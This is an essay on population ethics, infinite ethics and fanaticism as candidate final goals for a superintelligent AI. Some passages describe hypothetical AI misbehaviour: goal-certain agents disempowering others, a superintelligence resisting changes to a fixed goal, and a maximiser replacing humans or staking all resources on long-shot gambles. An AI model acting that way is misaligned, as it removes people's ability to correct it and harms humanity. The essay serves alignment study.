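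With a critical level of 10, Hell outranks Crowd, even though everyone in Crowd has a life worth living and everyone in Hell is in torment. Lowering the level makes such cases less extreme, but then a huge population of people just above the level can outrank any small, happy one.

Theodore Sider devised, but did not recommend, a rule that avoids the problems with adding people. It ranks happy people from most to least happy and gives each less weight than the one before. However, the rule favours inequality. If the second person counts half as much as the first, welfare levels of 100 and 20 are worth 100 + 10 = 110, while two people at 65 are worth 65 + 32.5 = 97.5, even though the equal outcome contains more total welfare.

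Person-affecting views start from the idea that we should make people happy but be, as the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, "neutral about making happy people". This neutrality cannot mean that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. If adding someone at welfare level 5 and adding the same person at level 100 were both exactly as good as adding nobody, they would be exactly as good as each other, but adding the person at level 100 is clearly better.

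The version in the table, necessitarianism, counts only people who exist whatever the AI does. It is neutral between Small and Extended, as intended. But nearly everyone in a settled universe would exist only because of the AI's choices, so the rule would ignore them. An AI following the rule would have no reason to fill a galaxy with blissful people rather than with different people whose lives were barely worth living.

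Another version adds up how far each person falls short of the best life they could have had in any available outcome, and picks the outcome with the smallest sum. The sum is 0 for Small and Extended, 990 for Crowd, and 2,000 for Mixed and Hell. This rule is also indifferent between the two galaxies, because nobody in either could have had a better life in the other. A third version treats outcomes with different people as impossible to rank. In the table it ranks only Small above Hell, so it gives very little guidance for a machine that creates people.

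### The repugnant conclusions

The total view's ranking of Crowd above Small is an instance of what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population in which everyone has the same very high welfare, there is a better population in which everyone has very low positive welfare, other things being equal. Parfit imagined the people in the second population living on potatoes and listening to Muzak.

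The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any such happy population and any number of lives with very negative welfare, a population made up of those terrible lives and enough barely good ones would be better. Arrhenius (2011) discusses it in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. Suppose the happy population has ten billion people at welfare level 100, and the alternative has ten billion people at −100 and many more at 0.01. On the total view, the alternative is better if it has more than 200 trillion people at 0.01. 200 trillion is far fewer than the 10²³ biological humans who, by Bostrom's estimate, could live in our supercluster.

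According to *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, any theory that implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion also implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can still reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion by giving suffering more weight. Doubling the weight, or multiplying it by a million, only increases the number of barely good lives needed. To avoid the conclusion this way, one must hold that no number of barely good lives could make up for the terrible ones.

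Both conclusions rank outcomes without regard to the resources needed to produce them. An AI with limited resources would create many barely good lives only if that produced more welfare than any other use of those resources, and hedonium would probably produce more. The Very Repugnant Conclusion matters more in practice because an AI that followed the total view would accept any amount of torment as a side effect of a plan, provided the welfare gained elsewhere even slightly outweighed it.

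### An impossibility theorem

Parfit hoped that someone would eventually find a theory without such implications, and called it Theory X. Arrhenius has since proved several theorems that seem to rule it out. The simplest, as Eckersley (2019) presents it in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, has four conditions:

1. Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
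2. Inequality Aversion: take any high, middle and low welfare levels, and any group at the high level. For some larger group at the low level, a population as big as both groups together, with everyone at the middle level, is at least as good as the two groups.
3. Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
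4. Dominance Addition: making all existing people better off while adding people with positive welfare does not make an outcome worse.

Suppose that ten people at 100 satisfy Quality, and that 1, 2 and 3 are all very low levels. Raise the ten to 101 and add 10,000 people at 1. By Dominance Addition, this is no worse. Now replace everyone with 10,010 people at 2. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good if enough people were added, and 10,000 stands for however many that takes. Next, raise all 10,010 people to 3, which is better by Egalitarian Dominance. So 10,010 people at 3 are better than ten people at 100. This contradicts Quality, which implies that the ten are at least as good as any population with very low welfare.

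Each rule in the table must break at least one condition. The total view breaks Quality, and the average view breaks Dominance Addition because the 10,000 newcomers lower the average from 100 to about 1.

Anyone willing to give up Dominance Addition can escape this theorem, so Arrhenius's 2011 version relies on weaker conditions. It keeps Egalitarian Dominance, adds four other conditions, and shows that no rule can satisfy all five. The first new condition is that giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for one person being slightly worse off. The second is that gains to enough worse-off people can make up for a slight loss to one well-off person. The third is that adding some particular number of terrible lives is at least as bad as adding any number of good lives. The fourth is that, whoever else exists, adding some excellent population is at least as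 good as adding some particular number of terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones.

Greaves points out that we can escape all of these theorems by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives, since the total view satisfies all the other conditions. Some philosophers do this and argue that our dislike of the conclusion comes from bias. Others deny that a series of slight losses could turn a very good life into a very bad one, which lets them hold that enough excellent lives outweigh any number of barely good ones. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* answers this second group with theorems about risky choices, which do not need the assumption about slight losses. Its author believes the total view is as satisfactory as such theories get, and accepts even the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

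### Whether an AI should have one certain utility function

Eckersley concluded that an AI making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function that gives every outcome a definite score. Any such function breaks one of the conditions, and Eckersley thought it irresponsible to commit a machine to breaking a particular one while people disagree so much about which one to give up. Training the AI on human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because any complete ranking it learns will also break one of the conditions.

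Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the goal instead. One way is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, so that the AI treats neither as better and does not treat them as equal. The proof above makes four comparisons that form a circle, and any three of them settle the fourth, so the AI has to leave at least two open.

The AI could also assign a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one of the four comparisons, so their probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one must be 25 per cent or more. In a circle of n comparisons, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong.

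The theorems show that our intuitions conflict, which is a problem for any goal that is supposed to respect them all, so they do not show that an uncertain utility function is a better goal than a certain one. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem does not assume a complete ranking, so an AI whose ranking has gaps still fails to satisfy the conditions as stated. The AI also has to act when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, choose at random or ask a human, but doing nothing also leads to an outcome, and the human has the same conflicting intuitions. Greaves notes that the theorems have counterparts about what one ought to choose, so refusing to call any outcome better does not avoid the conflict.

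Assigning probabilities to the views can also lead back to a single utility function. Suppose an AI gives equal credence to the total view and the average view and maximises the expected score. In the table, Small gets (1,000 + 100) ÷ 2 = 550 and Crowd gets (2,000 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1,000.5, so the AI again has a definite ranking, with Crowd above Small. To avoid this, it needs to use its uncertainty differently, such as by asking for supervision whenever no option is clearly ahead, which Eckersley also proposes.

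Eckersley's argument about disagreement is stronger. If nobody knows which intuition to give up, it is dangerous to make the choice permanent, and a superintelligence with a fixed final goal might do that. This would be true without any theorem, but the theorems also show that more thinking will not turn up a rule that keeps every intuition.

Eckersley also conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their goals will try to disempower only those that threaten a wide range of goals. Uncertainty about the goal may not restrain an AI, since energy and computing power are useful for increasing either total or average welfare.

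### Replacement, one human at a time

A goal of maximising total welfare would give all resources to the kind of being that gets the most welfare from them. Most other rules favour the same result. Suppose 100 happy humans use all available resources, and the resources that support one human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times that human's welfare. Ten super-beneficiaries then replace each human, one human at a time, until no humans remain. If every replacement makes things better, the future with no humans is the best in the sequence.

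Total and average welfare both rise each time ten super-beneficiaries replace one human. Prioritarians give less weight to the super-beneficiaries' extra welfare, but ten beings at least as happy as one human still contribute more than the human did, even if welfare above the best human level counts for nothing. A critical level could rule out the replacements only if it were above the super-beneficiaries' welfare, and then the human lives would make the world worse too.

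Person-affecting views count against some ways of replacing humans with super-beneficiaries. A necessitarian AI would object to killing a living person who would otherwise have lived on happily. But it would not object to letting today's people live out their lives and then creating super-beneficiaries instead of new humans. If outcomes with different people cannot be ranked, replacement is neither an improvement nor a loss.

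Group prioritarianism tries to show that replacing humanity would be worse, using nothing but welfare. It applies the prioritarian idea to groups instead of individuals:

Value = g(total welfare of humans) + g(total welfare of super-beneficiaries)

The more welfare a group already has, the less value a further unit adds. This fits some common intuitions. Suppose a nature reserve would let the last 100 polar bears live at 5 units a year, while a shopping centre on the same land would give 1,000 people an extra unit each. The shopping centre produces twice as much welfare, yet many people would choose the reserve.

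Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, and g is the square root. If humans get x per cent of the resources and super-beneficiaries get y per cent, the AI maximises √x + √(1,000y). The total is highest when y = 1,000x, so humans get about 0.1 per cent. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01 per cent. If g is a logarithm instead, the split is 50:50 however efficient super-beneficiaries are. The split therefore depends heavily on g, and the theory gives no way to choose it.

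The result also depends on what counts as a group. If each person is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to the same group, it becomes the total view. Both favour replacement. The view could also be gamed by creating new groups. A single group with 1,000 units of welfare is worth √1,000, or about 32. Mildly oppressing its bald members could split it into bald and non-bald halves, which together are worth nearly √500 + √500, or about 45.

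To prevent this, a group prioritarian can hold that outcomes containing different groups cannot be ranked. Creating an oppressed group would then not make the world better, but it wouldn't make it worse either, which is hard to accept. A future with only humans would also be neither better nor worse than one that humans share with super-beneficiaries. The view would protect humans once both groups existed, but it wouldn't help us decide whether to create super-beneficiaries.

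The value of benefiting people alive now would also depend on history. If the ancient Egyptians had a golden age, that would be a reason to give a chocolate bar to a non-Egyptian today. A supporter could welcome this, because reparations for past oppression also depend on history. A more serious problem arises when there are a few extremely rich royals and an enormous mass of people whose lives are barely worth living. If g approaches a ceiling and the masses are numerous enough, creating one more royal with a merely acceptable life does more good than doubling the welfare of everyone in the masses.

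### The monoculture problem

Even if humans kept a share, the rest of the universe might contain one life copied over and over. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft published in April 2026 and based on joint work with Christian Tarsney. It asks us to compare two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives. In Homogeneity, there are just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Most people would probably say that Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles imply the opposite:

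1. Pareto: if the same people exist in two worlds, nobody is worse off in the first and somebody is better off, the first is better.
2. Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each welfare level, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety has three people, a composer with welfare 98, a gardener with 99 and an explorer with 100. If the composer and the gardener rise to 100 while their lives stay as different as before, the result is better than Variety by Pareto. It is also exactly as good, by Anonymity, as a world with three copies of the explorer, since both worlds have three people at 100. The world with three copies of the explorer is therefore better than Variety.

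The total, average and critical-level views all give this ranking. Egalitarian views do too, as Forethought's overview of *The Saturation View* points out, because welfare in Homogeneity is perfectly equal. Variety can be better only if the value of a world depends on something besides its list of welfare levels.

MacAskill gives several reasons to value variety. Suppose an AI prevented a wonderful moment of falling in love, better than anything anyone has yet felt, so that it could repeat another moment that was very slightly better. This seems like a real loss. Most of us would also choose a long life full of different joys over a single joy repeated for ever, even with a guarantee against boredom. And the first person to reach the South Pole seems to have achieved more than the thousandth.

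One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the copies would have no real relationships, because the friends they remember would not exist. On theories that value friendship, their lives would therefore be much worse than the original's. That is a good objection to copying individuals, but an AI could copy whole communities instead. A universe full of identical, much improved Earths seems less disturbing than one full of identical people, and some people may not mind it at all.

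### How the Saturation View works

On the Saturation View, the more experiences of a similar kind already exist, the less another one adds. A type is a kind of experience, defined by such things as its mood, complexity and content, but not by how much welfare it contains. Similar types are close together and very different ones are far apart, so the types form a kind of landscape. An experience adds its welfare to its own type and, more weakly, to nearby types. The value of a world is

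V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

I⁺(s) is the total positive welfare that reaches type s, and I⁻(s) is the total negative welfare. The function φ turns these amounts into a number between 0 and 1, and it rises more and more slowly, so each added unit of welfare counts for less than the one before. C(s) is the most value that type s can contribute. The integral adds up the contributions across the landscape, and μ measures how much of the landscape a set of types covers.

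Suppose, for example, that there are only ten types, too far apart to affect one another, and that x units of welfare in a type are worth 10(1 − e^(−x/10)). A world with 100 units of welfare is then worth about 10 if all of them are in one type, and about 63 if they are spread evenly across the ten.

This can lead an AI to give up some welfare for variety. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, and that each unit produces 1 unit of welfare if used for the best type and 0.9 if used for any of the other nine. Putting everything into the best type would produce 100 units of welfare, with a total value of about 10. Dividing the resources equally among all ten types would produce only 91 units of welfare, but with a total value of about 60.

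The view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the landscape. Suppose there are 1,000 types of experience, each worth up to 10 in total, and barely good experiences can belong to only ten of them. Any number of barely good experiences is then worth less than 100, while excellent experiences of every type could be worth nearly 10,000. In the proof of the impossibility theorem, moving everyone to the same low level now has a downside, because some types of experience disappear.

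MacAskill says he makes the assumption about barely good experiences partly to get this result. The independent argument for it is that some experiences, such as creative insight, may not come in barely good forms. This argument doesn't apply to whole lives, since a life with great joys and nearly equal torments could be barely worth living and still include every kind of experience. MacAskill prefers to apply the view to experiences, and accepts that an enormous number of such lives could then be better than a smaller number of wonderful ones.

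An AI with this goal would have a reason to keep human kinds of experience in the universe, but not necessarily to keep humans. If digital minds could have the same experiences using fewer resources, it would use them instead. It would also have to consider kinds of experience far beyond human ones. In replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill adds that a future full of joyful and diverse lives could still miss most of the possible value if they were all of human origin, with nothing alien or AI-like among them.

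### Objections to valuing variety

Many critics think variety is good only for its effects. It helps people explore and learn, and it is a sensible hedge when nobody knows what is valuable. MacAskill agrees that variety has these benefits but still finds Homogeneity worse when they are set aside.

Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's life better. MacAskill answers that variety concerns the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who thinks art or nature is valuable in itself must also reject Pareto in its strict form. He also compares the lives in a population to the moments in a life. Someone who chooses a varied life gives some moments less pleasure than they could have had, but that is not a good objection to the choice.

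The comparison between a varied life and a varied universe seems weaker than the point about art. A person lives through all the moments of a varied life and may be glad of the variety, but nobody lives through all the lives in a universe. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, perhaps we are all living one life, and admits that this is a poetic way to put it. Someone who thinks that things are good only if they are good for somebody has little reason to accept that suggestion.

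The view also makes the value of new lives depend on what already exists elsewhere. A reader with an identical twin asked whether twins have less moral worth. According to Forethought's draft, similar experiences add up almost normally until there are astronomically many of them, so the existence of one twin, or of the whole of ancient Egypt, would make practically no difference to the value of a new life. Some dependence of this kind is hard to avoid, because Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved that, given some technical axioms, only the total view and critical-level views make unaffected lives irrelevant.

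A maximiser, however, could produce astronomical numbers of similar experiences. Another reader imagined that one person's first chocolate sweet, if nobody had ever tasted anything like it, could matter more than perfect bliss of an already common kind for any number of people. The formula implies this. In the illustration, once a type contains 100 units of bliss, any amount of further bliss of that type is worth less than 0.0005 in total, whereas a completely new pleasure of 0.001 units is worth about 0.001.

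Cosmos Institute, which runs programmes for people building AI, rejects the whole approach. Its *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, which John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". This knowledge is spread among millions of people, and much of it exists only in practice, so no theorist can collect it and calculate the best future. Mapping all possible experiences to match the intuitions of one philosopher and his collaborators means deciding in advance what future people have yet to find out.

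Forethought's draft concedes that the types, distances and ceilings are, for now, just mathematical structures chosen to produce a plausible theory. That is reasonable for a philosopher, who can revise them, but a superintelligence with the Saturation View as its final goal would need a specific value for every distance and ceiling, and might then resist changing them. Cosmos Institute's objection is therefore much stronger against making the view an AI's goal than against discussing it. But the objection doesn't include an alternative for the AI to follow, and the institute agrees that some futures are much better than others.

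MacAskill thinks the best argument against the view concerns very bad worlds. If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, then once there is enough suffering of a certain kind, more of it hardly matters, even though it is just as bad for the people who suffer. For example, if a type already contains 100 units of suffering, any amount of further suffering of that type reduces total value by less than 0.0005, and a new pleasure of 0.001 units would justify it. The draft calls this the "cheap suffering" problem.

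Alternatively, suffering could add up without limit while happiness has a ceiling. Then enough barely bad lives would outweigh any number of blissful ones, which is the Repugnant Conclusion in reverse, and a tiny risk of immense suffering could dominate every decision. MacAskill also considers giving suffering a higher ceiling than happiness. It would then take more suffering before additional suffering counted for little, but some amount of suffering would be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it.

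People also disagree about whether a hell with many different tortures is worse than one with the same torture repeated. MacAskill leans weakly towards thinking it is, but suggests that anyone who disagrees could treat all suffering as a single type. Variety would then not make a hell worse. This wouldn't solve the problem that extra suffering can count for very little, because all suffering would share one ceiling on its total badness, and even the first instance of a new kind of torture could add almost nothing.

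MacAskill argues that any theory with a limit on how bad a world can be has a similar problem if it also maximises expected value. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. You can do nothing, or choose an option that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, the theory recommends the second option. The Saturation View is therefore not uniquely bad, but giving it to a maximiser would still be worrying, because the maximiser would search for options like this.

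## Infinite populations and very small probabilities

Every aggregation rule so far starts from a finite list of welfare levels, but the real list may be infinite. Cosmologists suspect that the universe has no edge. Ord explains that it could still be finite, wrapping around like the surface of a sphere, or it could go on for ever. Inflation is an influential but disputed theory of the early universe. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, if this theory is right, anything that happens here has infinitely many near-perfect duplicates elsewhere. There would then be infinitely many happy beings and infinitely many miserable ones.

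Adding a trillion happy lives to infinite welfare still leaves infinite welfare, and infinite welfare minus infinite suffering has no definite value. No finite change affects the total, so an AI that maximises the total has no reason to prefer ending a famine to starting one. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis.

The AI doesn't even have to believe that the universe is infinite. Suppose a policy yields 1,000 units in a finite universe, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the universe contains infinite welfare and no suffering. The expected value is then

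0.999 × 1,000 + 0.001 × ∞ = ∞

and every other policy gets the same score. A real machine in this position might not sit still. It might do whatever its method of breaking ties happened to favour.

### Counting only what the AI can affect

The obvious way to avoid infinite totals is to add up welfare only in the accessible region, which the formula for the goal already does. In the standard model of cosmology, that region is finite even if the universe is not, and usable energy eventually runs out, so only finitely many beings can ever live there. The totals are therefore finite, and the AI can compare its policies.

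Counting only the welfare of beings that one agent can reach looks like an exception made for convenience, since the case for the proposal began with the premise that welfare matters wherever it occurs. Tarsney and Wilkinson give a better reason for the limit, a principle called Sum of Differences. It compares two outcomes by subtracting each being's welfare in one from its welfare in the other and adding up the results. Almost every theory that extends the total view to infinite worlds accepts this principle.

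| | Being 1 | Being 2 | Being 3 | Being 4 | All later beings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| Outcome B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 each |
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 each |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so A is better. Distant beings count as much as anyone else. They cancel out only because they fare the same either way.

A similar principle applies to risk. On some versions of the standard model, random fluctuations will go on producing conscious brains long after the stars have died, and what an AI does now could affect which brains appear. But the AI can't predict how, so the probability of any particular brain appearing at any particular place is the same under every policy, and the AI can also ignore these brains when comparing policies.

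This justification works only for a goal that adds up welfare. Whether a new life at level 50 raises or lowers average welfare depends on the average among everyone else, including beings the AI will never reach. An AI that averaged only over the accessible region would therefore be pursuing a different goal from one that averaged over everyone.

The repair also runs into trouble if the AI might affect infinitely many beings, which it can't rule out. Dark energy might fade enough to remove the limit on travel, a future civilisation might learn to create new universes, or some computer might perform infinitely many operations in a finite time. None of this is established physics, but even a small probability causes the problem. Suppose an infinite population, with everyone at level 1, has a 50 per cent chance of existing, and a policy raises that chance to 51 per cent. Each possible being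 gains 0.01 units of expected welfare, and infinitely many of these gains add up to infinity. Sum of Differences handles this case easily, but an AI that followed it would put infinite populations before any finite benefit, however unlikely those populations were.

Now suppose the infinite population would contain infinitely many beings at 1 and infinitely many at −1. The differences are 0.01 and −0.01, repeated without end. Adding them in pairs gives zero, but adding two gains for every loss gives infinity, so the principle gives no verdict. Tarsney and Wilkinson find it plausible that choices affecting the very long run involve trade-offs like this. If so, the AI might be unable to compare the options that matter most.

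Distant copies of the AI cause a different problem, even if the accessible region is certainly finite. In an infinite universe, infinitely many AIs almost exactly like this one would face the same decision. The AI can't affect them, but its choice is evidence about theirs. Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its act would cause, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for. Under evidential decision theory, a goal limited to the accessible region ignores nearly everything at stake. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that if the AI treats uncertainty about decision theory like any other uncertainty, even a small credence in such a theory may make the copies relevant to its decision.

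This can cause a problem even though a policy that is best here should also be best for the copies. Suppose a policy gives one being 3 units and takes 2 from another. Within the AI's own region, that is a gain of 1. If infinitely many copies do the same, the differences are 3, −2, 3, −2 and so on. Their sum depends on the order in which they are added, so Sum of Differences can no longer be used to judge the policy.

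### Growing regions and infinite numbers

One way to fix the order is to add up the welfare inside a sphere centred on the Earth as the sphere grows. One world counts as better than another if its total is higher for every sphere above some size. In the case of the copies, each region adds a net 1, so the policy is better by this rule.

Suppose two worlds each have infinitely many planets, with one being on each planet. Everyone has a welfare of +2 in the first world and +1 in the second. Ordinary addition gives infinity for both. Sum of Differences favours the first world if the same beings exist in both. If the beings are different, it gives no verdict, because every +2 counts as a gain and every +1 as a loss. Comparing total welfare within growing regions favours the first world whoever lives there, because a sphere containing *n* planets holds 2*n* units of welfare in the first world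 and *n* in the second.

However, this verdict depends on where the planets are. If the second world's planets are packed three times as densely, the same sphere holds 3*n* units and the second world ranks higher. Forethought's draft objects that moving identical happy planets an inch closer together could justify adding any finite number of dystopias.

Rearrangement can even turn a good world into a bad one. Suppose there are infinitely many beings at +2 and infinitely many at −1, with one on each planet. If they alternate, 100 planets hold 100 − 50 = 50 units of well-being. If there are three beings at −1 for every one at +2, 100 planets hold 50 − 75 = −25. Both patterns can use the same beings with the same lives. An AI that could create infinite populations might gain something by rearranging them, but an AI that could affect only a finite region would gain nothing by moving planets,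 because a large enough sphere would contain them all either way.

Comparing growing regions also gives only a ranking, and an AI that maximises expected value needs a measure of *how much* better one outcome is than another. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) provides one using the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinite numbers and follows the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If ω is the infinite number of planets, the first world is worth 2ω and the second ω. Adding one more being at +2 raises the first to 2ω + 2, which is larger than 2ω, so finite changes matter again. Ord thinks it would be rash to give up our values about finite situations because we fear they can't work in infinite ones.

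The hyperreals don't give a unique value to a world whose successive generations have welfare of +1, −2, +3, −4 and so on. After N generations the running total is about N/2 if N is odd and −N/2 if N is even. The world is therefore worth about ω/2 if ω is odd and about −ω/2 if ω is even, and mathematicians can construct the hyperreals either way. Ord suggests treating a comparison as settled only if every construction gives the same result. Forethought's draft replies that this leaves too much unsettled, and that the sums still depend on the order of the beings in space and time.

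No way of comparing infinite worlds can keep every principle that seems obvious for finite ones. Suppose a world has exactly one being at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative, and each being's welfare rises by 1. Everyone is better off, yet there is still exactly one being at each level. We have to deny either that helping everyone makes a world better or that two worlds with the same number of beings at each level are equally good.

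Tarsney and Wilkinson also describe a result that matters more to a programmer. Nobody can explicitly write down a rule that ranks every pair of infinite worlds, counts helping everyone as an improvement, and treats worlds as equally good if they differ only in which of finitely many beings gets which welfare level. An AI's goal therefore has to leave some pairs of infinite worlds unranked or give up one of the other two conditions.

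### Gambling with the accessible region

Very small probabilities cause trouble even if every outcome is finite. Suppose an AI can fill the accessible region with happy lives for certain, which is worth 1. Or it can stake everything on a one in 10²⁰ chance of an outcome 10³⁰ times as good, with nothing if it loses. The gamble's expected value is

10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰

which is ten billion times the value of the certain outcome, so the AI takes the gamble. An AI that had taken such a gamble every second since the Big Bang would still have less than a 1 per cent chance of having won even once.

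Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the view that a gamble on a large enough finite prize is better than a guaranteed outcome, however small the chance of winning and however good the guaranteed outcome. Anyone who maximises expected welfare and sets no upper limit on how much welfare can count has to accept this, because a larger prize can always make up for a smaller probability.

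Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities. One will certainly save a life by distributing bednets. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, positronium might allow blissful minds to live indefinitely. A fanatic funds the research even if the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

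A fanatical superintelligence might use the galaxies in the same way. Suppose a galaxy full of happy lives is worth 1 unit, and using the galaxy for physics experiments instead raises the chance of a discovery worth 10³⁰ units by one in 10²⁵. The experiments are then worth 100,000 units in expectation, so the AI uses every galaxy for research. If the experiments fail, it could keep looking for other possible loopholes in physics, as long as their expected value is high enough, and use up all the energy within reach without creating a single happy being.

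Other agents could exploit this. Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back with interest. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Robin Hanson suggested that a claim to control the fate of N people is less likely to be true the larger N is. If the probability is inversely proportional to N, promising more no longer helps the mugger. Yudkowsky objected that someone who reasoned this way would reject a claim of huge influence even with overwhelming evidence for it. That seems a serious flaw here, because a superintelligence about to settle billions of galaxies would have such influence.

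Prizes with no upper limit can also bring back the paralysis. A gamble might offer a half chance of 2 units, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on for ever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite. Any policy with even a tiny chance of leading to this gamble, and no comparable risk of loss, also has infinite expected value. Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest that options like this may be a greater challenge than infinite worlds.

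### Why some philosophers accept fanaticism

Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming that we should maximise expected value. One argument, from Nicholas Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. Swapping this for a 99.9999 per cent chance of saving ten billion lives seems an excellent trade. Accepting another equally slight drop in the chance of success to save vastly more lives seems excellent too, and so on. After about 46 million trades, the chance is below one in 10²⁰. If every trade is an improvement, the final gamble is better than the certainty of saving one life. Wilkinson admits that an opponent could refuse one of the trades and might consider this a minor drawback.

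But refusing the gamble has consequences. Suppose that 1 unit for certain is at least as good as a tiny chance of any prize. Either this also holds for every smaller certain benefit, or it fails for some.

If it is, somewhere between the tiny chance and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities where any benefit at the higher one is at least as good as any prize at the lower one. In an example from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument, we would sometimes have to prefer a benefit of 0.0000001 units to a vast payoff because the smaller benefit was very slightly more likely.

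If it isn't, multiplying all the stakes by the same number can change which of two gambles is better. That would make sense for money, since a rich person has less use for another pound than a poor person does. Wilkinson thinks it makes no sense for moral value, because a second unit of value is by definition worth as much as the first.

The argument that bears most directly on AI design concerns ancient Egypt. Suppose an AI scores outcomes by x ÷ (x + 100), where x is all the welfare that ever exists, so every positive total scores below 1. The AI can either add 10 units of welfare for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of adding 200.

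| Welfare that exists anyway | Score of the certain 10 | Expected score of the gamble | The AI picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0909 | 0.0667 | The certain 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.9099 | 0.9105 | The gamble |

If nobody knows how happy the ancient Egyptians were, an AI that rejects fanaticism may have to find out before it can decide what to do, even though nothing it does will affect them. Wilkinson finds this absurd. Opponents of fanaticism who avoid this problem often have another odd one. They won't rank two gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more.

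Counting only welfare in the accessible region would exclude the ancient Egyptians, but Sum of Differences can't justify that exclusion here because this goal does not simply add up welfare. The date used to define the region also matters. If the AI redefined the region every day, it would stop counting the welfare it had already produced, and its attitude to risk would change.

### Refusing the gamble

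Most people reject fanaticism because it seems incredible. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. This is a good reason to distrust a first reaction, but many people who understand how small 10⁻²⁰ is still find the gamble mad.

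Bradley Monton argues that each of us lives only once, so we can't repeat our gambles often enough for the wins to make up for the losses. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns the whole world, where countless agents make separate decisions, and enough fanatical choices will eventually succeed. That reply is much weaker for a superintelligence staking the whole accessible region at once. An infinite universe might strengthen it, since about one in every 10²⁰ distant AIs that took a similar gamble would win. But this requires the gambles to be independent. If the AIs all bet on the same unknown law of physics, they all win or all lose.

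The most popular way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how valuable an outcome can be. If no outcome can be worth more than Vmax, a gamble that yields a prize with probability *p* and nothing otherwise is worth at most *p* × Vmax. An AI that can have *v* for certain therefore refuses any such gamble if *p* is below *v* ÷ Vmax. If the limit is 1,000 times the value of filling the accessible region with happy lives, the AI refuses to stake the region on any prize with a probability below one in 1,000.

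The height of the ceiling therefore determines how much risk the AI takes, and it is hard to see what could justify a particular height. The Saturation View at least bases its ceiling on the limited number of kinds of experience. But Forethought's draft acknowledges that in an infinite universe, other civilisations may already have saturated every kind we could produce, so even this view might leave an AI with almost nothing to gain. Any ceiling also makes the AI nearly indifferent to enormous further benefits once total value is close to it, and a matching limit on badness means that further suffering counts for almost nothing near that limit.

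Ignoring tiny probabilities keeps welfare additive, but the results depend on how the AI divides up the possibilities. Suppose it ignores anything less likely than one in 10¹⁵, and a plan carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the AI distinguishes 10¹⁴ equally likely versions of the catastrophe by the exact time and place at which it starts, each has a probability of one in 10¹⁶, so the AI ignores them all and goes ahead with the plan. Tarsney and Wilkinson acknowledge that it is difficult to formulate a sensible version of the policy.

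Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) offers a more permissive rule. It forbids an option only if some alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching at least one. In the gamble with the accessible region, the certain outcome has the better chance of reaching a value of 1 and the gamble has the better chance of reaching 10³⁰, so the rule permits both.

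Tarsney thinks this rule also works better for infinite worlds. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the universe is infinitely good, a 40 per cent chance that it is infinitely bad, and a 10 per cent chance that it is finite, in which case the AI can raise its value from 10 to 20. The expected values are undefined, but under the rule the AI should still make the improvement.

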